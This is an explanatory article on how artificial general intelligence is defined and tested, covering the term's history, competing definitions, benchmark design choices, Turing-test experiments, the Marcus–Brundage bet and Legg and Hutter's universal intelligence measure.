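# Measuring artificial general intelligence: definitions and tests

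## What AGI means and what a test of it consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, usually compared with that of humans. Narrow AI, by contrast, does a single job, such as playing chess. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both pursue AGI as a stated goal, but researchers and companies have not agreed on what would count as reaching it. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said on a podcast that AGI had already arrived. The host, Lex Fridman, had asked him to judge by whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that few researchers accept that criterion, and that days earlier a team at Google DeepMind had proposed one based on ten human mental faculties.

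Disputes about whether a system is AGI are often about what the term means rather than what the system can do. In 2023, Microsoft researchers wrote that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the two sides of the debate largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it amounted to general intelligence. More test results cannot settle this disagreement until both sides have said which results would count.

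### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 conference paper on arms races by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland. He discussed AGI as a technology that could run a war economy without people. He meant systems that at least equal the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where someone would otherwise need a human mind. His criterion was whether they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and they did not have to be conscious or have any competence irrelevant to their use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the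 words "industrial or military" when quoting him, which makes his definition sound more purely intellectual than it was.

Gubrud's paper was largely forgotten, and the term in use today was coined separately. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about broadly capable AI with the provisional title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he said in an interview with MIRI, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Neither man knew of Gubrud's paper. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel explains that the editors decided against "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", would have insulted the builders of existing systems, and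 because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He also liked that "general" echoed the general factor, or *g*, the statistical quantity psychologists use to account for the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together.

By the book's own definition, an AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was created. This definition distinguished the editors' project from chess programs, but it was hardly enough to base a test on, since nobody had specified what degree was reasonable or which problems mattered.

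In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term AGI caught on among researchers who felt their field had shrunk to single tasks after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Its scope then narrowed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky had predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. When it became clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects, Mitchell says, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

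### How the short definitions differ

Legg now counts a system as AGI if it can manage "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn quotes him and asks which things and which people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, answers the second question by specifying a well-educated adult. Both definitions compare a system's mental abilities with a person's. OpenAI's 2018 Charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while the researcher François Chollet focuses on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

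A machine can have one of these properties and lack the others. A system trained on vast amounts of accounting, contract law and computer code might do most office work better than the staff it replaces, but need months of retraining whenever a tax form changes. It might come close to satisfying the Charter, but it would do badly by Chollet's measure. Another system might grasp any new puzzle from three examples but know no law or bookkeeping. It would learn efficiently, but no employer would have a use for it yet. A machine with exactly the memory, perception and reasoning of an ordinary adult would meet Legg's definition but not the Charter's, because it would equal people at their work without outperforming them. Gubrud's definition, the oldest, is closer to OpenAI's than to Legg's because he also cared about whether the machine could take over the job.

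*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, finds a similar split in the research literature between high performance across diverse tasks and the ability to accumulate and recombine skills. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality from machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs, its capacity to train for any task, and its performance on kinds of data absent from its training. A system could improve on one of these without improving on the others.

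### Six choices in a measurement of AGI

Deciding whether a system is an AGI requires an operational definition, which states a procedure and the result that determines whether the term applies. Alan Turing supplied one for machine thinking in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge reads a typed conversation and tries to tell the machine from the person.

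Most current tests of AI are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 of them in *Measuring what Matters* and broke each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. A test of AGI needs more parts because it usually compares a machine with people and must give a yes-or-no answer. Its designer makes six choices: the property to measure, the tasks to sample, the human baseline, the testing conditions, the rule for combining scores, and the threshold.

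Reasoning is what social scientists call a construct, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Testers cannot measure it directly, so they have to infer it from performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its designers mean it to measure. In an example from Burden's *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a written intelligence test has very little construct validity for a dog, which would score nothing, whatever its intelligence, because it cannot read. One check is to compare tests with one another. If several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should agree with each other more than with scores on unrelated tests. Such agreement is useful evidence but not conclusive, since benchmarks that share a flaw will also agree. Bean and colleagues found some argument for construct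 validity in only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed, and nearly half of the definitions that those articles gave for the phenomena they set out to measure were contested.

The tasks in a test are a sample of the many its designer could have used, and a skewed sample gives misleading results. Bean and colleagues use the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them does not predict how it will handle awkward numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks in their review used any random sampling.

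Even a good sample of test items becomes less useful if the items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. When researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models did markedly worse on them than on the originals, which suggests that some of the originals were in the training data. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test is contaminated. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* points out that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to the test data while it was building its model o3. That access weakens o3's score as evidence, though it does not prove that the problems were in the training data.

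A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group can determine whether a system counts as human-level. If a system scores 70% on a test where the typical adult scores 60% and the typical specialist 90%, it is above a baseline drawn from adults in general but below one drawn from specialists. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, arguing that real-world tasks require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood, usually through schooling. Most benchmarks have no human baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with humans in 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. Even when a system matches a human score, that doesn't imply equal ability on other tasks. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do much of lawyers' other work, but Mitchell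 warns in Scientific American that the same inference may fail for a machine.

A model usually takes a test inside a harness, the software that sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. If the harness includes a web search tool, a test of what the model remembers about historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues, who give this example, would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and let the human participants use the same tools. They concede the odd consequence that a model then counts as more intelligent in a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

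The number of attempts also matters, because language models produce their answers partly at random and the same model may fail a task once and solve it the next time. In one study that Bean and colleagues cite, the highest scores came from outputs that the models produced only rarely. The models could do the tasks, but would usually have failed on a single attempt. Testers will therefore report different abilities for the same model depending on whether they allow one attempt or count the best of fifty.

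How a test combines scores matters because current systems tend to have a jagged profile, meaning that they match or exceed people in some areas and are markedly weak in others. If a system fully matched people in nine abilities out of ten but had no long-term memory, its mean score would be 90%, while a rule that uses only the lowest score would give it zero. *A Definition of AGI* condenses ten domains into a single percentage, whereas Burnell and colleagues keep ten separate scores and treat a shortfall in any one as proof that the system lacks human generality. A single number would lose little information if abilities in machines rose and fell together, as the general factor describes for people, but a jagged profile is a reason to doubt that they do.

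The last choice is the threshold, the level of performance or breadth at which a system counts as AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg uses two thresholds. "Minimal AGI" handles the cognitive tasks that most people can perform, and "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, up to creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He expected three to six years to pass between them, so two people who agree with him on which property defines AGI but use different thresholds could date its arrival years apart.

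A threshold also requires a test that can measure ability above it. A test is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Burden notes that two systems may differ in ability even if both score 99%.

### Two ways to find out whether a system can do arithmetic

When testing whether a system can do arithmetic, for example, designers can make all six choices before the test begins or leave some to an examiner's judgment during it.

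A benchmark-based test gives a system a fixed set of tasks and scores it by a fixed rule. For example, a tester might write 100 addition problems, eighty with numbers of up to four digits and twenty with fifteen-digit numbers. The system gets one attempt at each, without a calculator, and an answer counts only if it matches the key. If the system solves all eighty short problems and five of the long ones, it scores 85%. Anyone who gives another system the same 100 problems under the same conditions can compare the two scores.

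A capability-based test assesses whether a system has a stated ability. The examiner chooses whatever tasks best show that ability as she goes, rather than following a fixed list. For example, an examiner testing addition starts with short sums and lengthens the numbers until the system makes mistakes, at about thirteen digits. She sees from the wrong answers that it is losing carried digits, so she tells it to write out its working column by column, and it then adds thirty-digit numbers correctly and consistently. Next she hides sums in a story about a warehouse, then invents a notation that uses letters for digits, and the system handles both. She reports that it can add whole numbers of up to about twelve digits at sight, and of at least thirty digits with written working.

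The phrase "time after time" is essential to her finding. *Just aware enough* (2026) cites the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, who define a model as having a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One lucky answer would not meet that standard. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) also distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it on a given occasion (performance), so a single failure does not show that the ability is missing.

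The distinction is an older one that has gone by other names. *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) contrasts task-oriented evaluation with ability-oriented evaluation, which characterises a system by its cognitive abilities instead of by the tasks its makers designed it for. Burden contrasts performance-oriented with capability-oriented evaluation. In his maze example, a performance-oriented evaluator reports the percentage of mazes solved, while a capability-oriented evaluator reports the largest size of maze that the system solves reliably. This is not quite the same distinction as in the arithmetic example. The examiner there differs from the benchmark's author in how she gathers her evidence as well as in how she reports it, whereas a fixed set of mazes graded by size could yield a capability-oriented report.

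The benchmark score depends on the mix of questions, the examiner's limits depend on what the examiner thinks to try, and neither choice affects the other result. If the benchmark had contained forty long sums and sixty short ones, the same system, with the same success rates on each kind, would have scored 70% instead of 85%. An examiner who had not thought to ask for written working would have reported a limit of twelve digits instead of thirty.

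## Pass-or-fail tests

The oldest proposals for testing machine intelligence let a human judge choose the questions. They produce a single pass-or-fail verdict rather than a list of abilities. This makes the results easy to announce, but the claim that a system is intelligent then depends entirely on one threshold.

### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a parlour game that involves no machine. An interrogator sits in one room, and a man and a woman sit in another. The interrogator knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. They communicate by teleprinter so the interrogator can't hear their voices.

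Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. The test therefore compares two error rates. If interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine that misleads them in 30 out of 100 has done as well as the man. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In what most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator only has to tell a human from a machine.

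Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on imitating specific individuals, points out that this figure was a forecast, though people often mistake it for the pass mark.

The game tests breadth because the interrogator can ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100, as a person's might be. Turing conceded that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, just as a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by his slow arithmetic. He thought this objection would not matter if a machine did play the game well. On his view failure proves little, so the test's value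 depends on what a pass shows.

### The three-party experiment

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes experiments whose first results Jones and Bergen released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then had to pick the human. The median game had eight messages and lasted 4.2 minutes.

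The researchers tested three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and older GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. For comparison, they added ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. In a minimal prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also gave it the game's instructions and some recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

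A system's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, so Jones and Bergen counted a system as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human.

| System and prompt | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
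| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, both GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in almost three out of four games. They usually spotted ELIZA, so they were not just guessing. Language models also won most of their games when interrogators had 15 minutes instead of five to notice a difference. In that repeat, with 205 new participants, LLaMa won 56% of its games, GPT-5 (which replaced the discontinued GPT-4.5) won 59%, and ELIZA won 17%.

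### Why passing did not settle the question of AGI

The results in the lower half of the table are the best reason to doubt that the test measures general ability. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73% without improving its reasoning. GPT-4o, which can write software and explain a contract, did no better than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's words into questions. A test with good construct validity for general intelligence would score GPT-4o higher than ELIZA.

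Jones and Bergen defend the prompt by arguing that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would identify itself as an AI. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models passed, but it does not make the test a measure of intelligence.

In the transcripts, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often cited the witness's writing style as the reason for a verdict. Their verdicts were among the more accurate when they judged a witness human for not knowing something that an AI would know, so a machine could lose by showing too much of its ability. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, which explains how a machine can beat real people at it. They add that a machine cannot pass with simple tricks alone, because it must seem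 more human than its human rival about half the time. Even so, seeming human for fifteen minutes requires only some of the abilities that definitions of AGI mention.

The result also depends on who is judging, since the undergraduates were harder to fool than the Prolific participants. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data and a wide gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They let the model write its own role prompt. The games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. When judges relied on linguistic cues, such as colloquial Finnish, they were wrong more often than right. Segersven and Henttonen see the test as a way to find out whether a machine can pass as a member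 of a particular community.

The model passed by the study's criterion, but 36 verdicts are weak evidence that judges could not tell it from the human. Even if judges could identify the human about 65% of the time, a study of this size would fail to detect this in roughly half of all attempts. A rule that counts "no significant difference" as a pass is easier to satisfy when the study is small.

### Coffee, college and creativity

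Other pass-or-fail tests add abilities that a typed conversation leaves out. In 2007 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in an unfamiliar house. Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in 2012. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), the robot must enter an average American house, identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee.

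The coffee test adds perception and physical action in an unfamiliar place. A narrow robot that could not make toast could still pass if its builders trained it on thousands of kitchens and coffee machines. One commenter on *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions* would ban robots with a built-in coffee maker, but that would prevent only the crudest shortcut. MIRI's article gives self-driving cars as an earlier example. An AI researcher in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, but Google developed its cars partly by mapping almost every road in the country in advance.

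Goertzel's robot college student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take classes the same way people do, and earn a degree. It adds learning over several years and across many courses. Its weakness is that a degree mostly certifies what a student knows at the end. A machine trained on the textbooks and past papers could pass the exams without learning anything in class. GPT-4, for example, scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam without taking law classes. A stricter version would have to test the machine on material created after its training.

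The Lovelace test requires originality. It is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed the test in *Creativity, the Turing test, and the (better) Lovelace test* (2001) because they thought Turing's game encouraged programmers to build tricks. A system passes if it produces an output that it can repeat, that did not come from a hardware fault, and that its designer cannot explain even with full knowledge of the system and the resources to study it.

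Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports the objection that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the system could explain its output given enough time. The test becomes too easy if "explain" means tracing in detail how the system arrives at a particular output, because engineers cannot do this for a large neural network. A network that only plays Go might then pass with a surprising move. The test would be measuring the limits of the network's designers' understanding, which has little to do with the machine's breadth.

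In Riedl's own version, a judge asks for a type of work, such as a story, and sets conditions it must meet. His example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy, and the girl has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects requests that an average person could not realistically meet. The judge adds one condition per round until the system fails, and the system's score is the average number of rounds across many judges. The work does not have to be beautiful. A system that can only write fiction could do very well if the judges ask only for stories, though Riedl argues that storytelling requires common sense, planning and an understanding of other minds. He set no pass mark, and told MIT Technology Review that drawing a definite boundary for intelligence was "ultimately futile".

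Nils Nilsson's employment test and the Turing-AGI Test in Andrew Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) are based on paid work instead.

### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

A longer list of tasks makes it harder for a narrow system to pass. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published such a list in December 2024 as the terms of a bet. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known sceptic of generative AI. Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. The tasks, in shortened form, are:

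1. Follow a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about its characters and plot.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
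5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
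10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Both men agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity; if not, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges with broad discretion decides the outcome. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The judges consider whether a task is feasible on those terms, so it can count even if no one has attempted it.

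Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as hard even for the most proficient humans. A system that completes eight of the ten must therefore complete at least two from the hardest group. Almost no human could do that, so failing the test doesn't show that a system lacks the breadth of an ordinary person.

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has a stake in the answer, and evidence on three of the tasks complicates his claim.

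The evidence for the video game task is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments and must work out the goal without instructions. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Marcus had seen these results when he wrote his post. They show that Astra can learn new puzzle games quickly, but the task covers "almost any" video game, and many commercial games are far larger and demand fast reactions.

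The discovery task also has a strong candidate. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced that a more capable internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. The proof is difficult enough by any reasonable standard, but the judges would still have to decide whether a result in pure mathematics counts as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery, and how much the researchers guided the model.

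Astra then put that proof into formal language and verified it, which is the skill the tenth task requires, applied to a very hard case. But one proof doesn't show that a system can reliably do the full task, which requires it to formalise proofs from 20 papers in different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right.

A generous judge might credit AI with all three tasks, which would still leave it five short of eight. Marcus, who is a party to the bet, judged the other seven in a brief statement that isn't backed by a task-by-task examination. Judging several of these tasks also depends heavily on taste. For example, people disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer even when humans write them.

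### Do critics move the goalposts?

Defenders of AI progress often complain that critics change the criterion whenever a machine meets it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* presents this argument sympathetically. People stopped treating chess as a sign of thought after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once machines have it, to keep humans distinct.

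A pass can expose a flaw in the test. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour, though they also warned that some trick might produce excellent chess and reveal little about human thought. Machines later beat the best players without being able to do much else. If chess had remained the criterion, those machines would have counted as generally intelligent.

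Many critics of the Turing test objected to it long before a machine passed it, which counts against the charge that they moved the goalposts. In 1995 Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* that passing it was not a sensible goal for the field. Bringsjord and his colleagues complained about tricksters in 2001, and Marcus (2017) wrote that machines could pass "for the wrong reasons", eight years before GPT-4.5 passed. The effect of the persona prompt later supported their objections. The charge is fairer against people who treated the test as decisive, and in 2017 Marcus thought that this included most of the general public. Melanie Mitchell conceded part of the point in *Science* in 2024, writing that the test would probably become another casualty of "our shifting conceptions of intelligence" (quoted in the blog post *What I Read*, 2024).

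Marcus's criteria have become easier in some ways and harder in others. The five tasks that Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) offered as a bet to Elon Musk already included the novel, code and proof tasks in much the same form. The 2024 bet dropped a cooking task, because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the outcome to depend on hardware, and softened the proof task. Both changes made the list easier for AI. But the 2024 bet also added the prize-winning books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries, so a system that could do everything on the 2022 list except cook would now have at most four of the eight successes it needs. Brundage agreed to these harder terms before anyone knew the results, so they are a fair basis for the bet, but they set a higher bar for AGI than Marcus did in 2022.

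## Measures defined without reference to humans

The Turing test, the robot college student and the Marcus–Brundage list all use tasks from human life, which makes them poorly suited to measuring something very unlike a person. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) point out that memory and arithmetic questions, which appear in some intelligence tests for people, are trivial for a computer. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent, whatever its senses, hardware or goals.

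### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter condensed psychologists' definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this exact, they used the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Nobody tells the agent its goal, so it has to work out what earns rewards, much as a dog learns a trick from treats.

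The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward. The set includes every environment that a computer program can describe, provided that its rewards never add up to more than 1.
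- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

K also depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs these programs. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, so K has no definite value until someone chooses the machine.

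The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with each extra bit of complexity. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight if the total is to be finite. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in simple environments, which carry more weight in its score.

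Some agents can be ranked without calculating their scores. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the most obvious patterns. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, since it excels in one fairly complex environment and is useless in the rest. A crude learner that records which actions have led to rewards beats the random agent. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

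The formula has no human baseline. It could rank two systems, but it could not establish that either was an AGI unless someone added a threshold. Legg and Hutter do not know where people would fall on the scale. They say it would take experiments to find out how well a person does in complex environments.

### How the choice of machine can reverse a ranking

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards the agent for pressing the same button every time, another for alternating between two buttons, and the third for following a longer pattern. Agent A is good at repetition and little else, while agent B is good at everything except repetition.

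| Environment | K | Weight | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Alternate | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Longer pattern | 5 | 0.031 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results gives A a score of 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.006 = 0.256 and B a score of 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028 = 0.241. A scores higher even though B does much better in two of the three environments.

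Now suppose a different reference machine has a built-in instruction for switching buttons, which makes alternation simpler to program than repetition. This swaps the first two complexities, so "repeat" has K = 3 and "alternate" has K = 2. The agents behave as before, but A's score falls to 0.169 and B's rises to 0.303.

Any two reference machines can simulate each other with the help of a translation program, so their values of K differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every environment. When the environments are simple, that constant can still be large enough to change how agents rank. In the example, a difference of one bit reversed the ranking, and a real translation program would be much longer than that. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change which agent scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the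 machines are simple, but possibly significant for agents less complex than the machine itself.

### From the formula to a test

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can compute K in every case. If one could, someone could write a short program that goes through all strings of bits in order, computes K for each, and prints the first one whose K is above a million. This search program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, only programs longer than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K for every string. A tester can find only an upper limit. A 500-bit program for an environment proves that K is at most 500, but the tester could rule out a shorter one only by knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and some of them run for ever.

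In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn the definition into a test that would work for people, animals, machines and extraterrestrials. They replaced K with a computable quantity based on work by Leonid Levin, which adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its running time, so a short program that takes extremely long to respond no longer counts as simple. They also replaced the definition's infinite set of environments with a finite sample and limited the length of each interaction.

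They also found a problem with the weights. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the total weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". A genius who was careless with very simple tasks would therefore score poorly. But choosing environments with high K does not guarantee difficulty, because all of an environment's complexity might appear only after one particular sequence of twenty button presses. An agent that never hits on that sequence would find the environment simple.

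Many environments also reveal nothing about the agent, such as one that always gives the same reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore allow only environments in which the agent can always still affect its future rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random actions must have an expected average reward of zero, so that a positive score indicates more than luck. The test adapts to the agent, so that a weak one does not spend the session on tasks it cannot do, or a strong one on trivial tasks. They call it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves the longer the test runs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) introduced another practical test based on the same formula, and argued for a suite of such tests, each emphasising a different aspect of intelligence.

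### People against a simple algorithm

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a simplified prototype of the anytime test and gave it to 20 staff and PhD students from a university department. They gave the same exercises to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward each action in a given situation will bring.

The player moves between cells on a screen. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visit. They are shown as neutral symbols, so the player does not know which is which. A good strategy is to work out the patterns, then follow Good and avoid Evil. Each test had seven environments, with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves.

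The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, which is some evidence that the complexity measure captured difficulty. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and concluded that the test was probably not general enough to put people and machines on one scale.

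Some features of the experiment favoured the algorithm. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and picked the best for this kind of environment. The prototype also left out the adaptive part of the anytime test, so the result does not refute the full design. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspected a deeper fault in the test's selection of environments. Favouring short programs produces worlds with simple patterns and no rich interaction, where people have little use for social skills or accumulated knowledge. The researchers wanted environments that gave more weight to both.

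Insa Cabrera (2011) explains in his master's thesis, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, that one aim of the experiment was to check whether differences in score matched the expected differences in intelligence. This is a reasonable check of construct validity, but it brings back the reference to humans. The researchers judged the test inadequate because it failed to place people above an algorithm, Q-learning, that they already believed to be less intelligent. Without such a belief, they could equally have concluded that Q-learning was as intelligent as a PhD student.

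### Bennett's objection and the artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, argues that the dependence on a reference machine results from a more basic mistake. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as a property of software, but software does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the result counts as a success depends on the environment. The same program may succeed in one robot body and fail in another. Bennett calls the idea of a software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate and interact through the pineal gland. Bennett argues that the Turing machine now plays the gland's role in AI.

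He cites a result that any agent can be optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure if one picks the right reference machine. For example, an agent that always presses the left button can be optimal on a machine contrived so that the shortest program describes a world that rewards exactly this behaviour, because that world then dominates the score. Bennett makes the same complaint about Chollet's measure. Chollet, in turn, criticises universal measures for ignoring the knowledge that humans start with.

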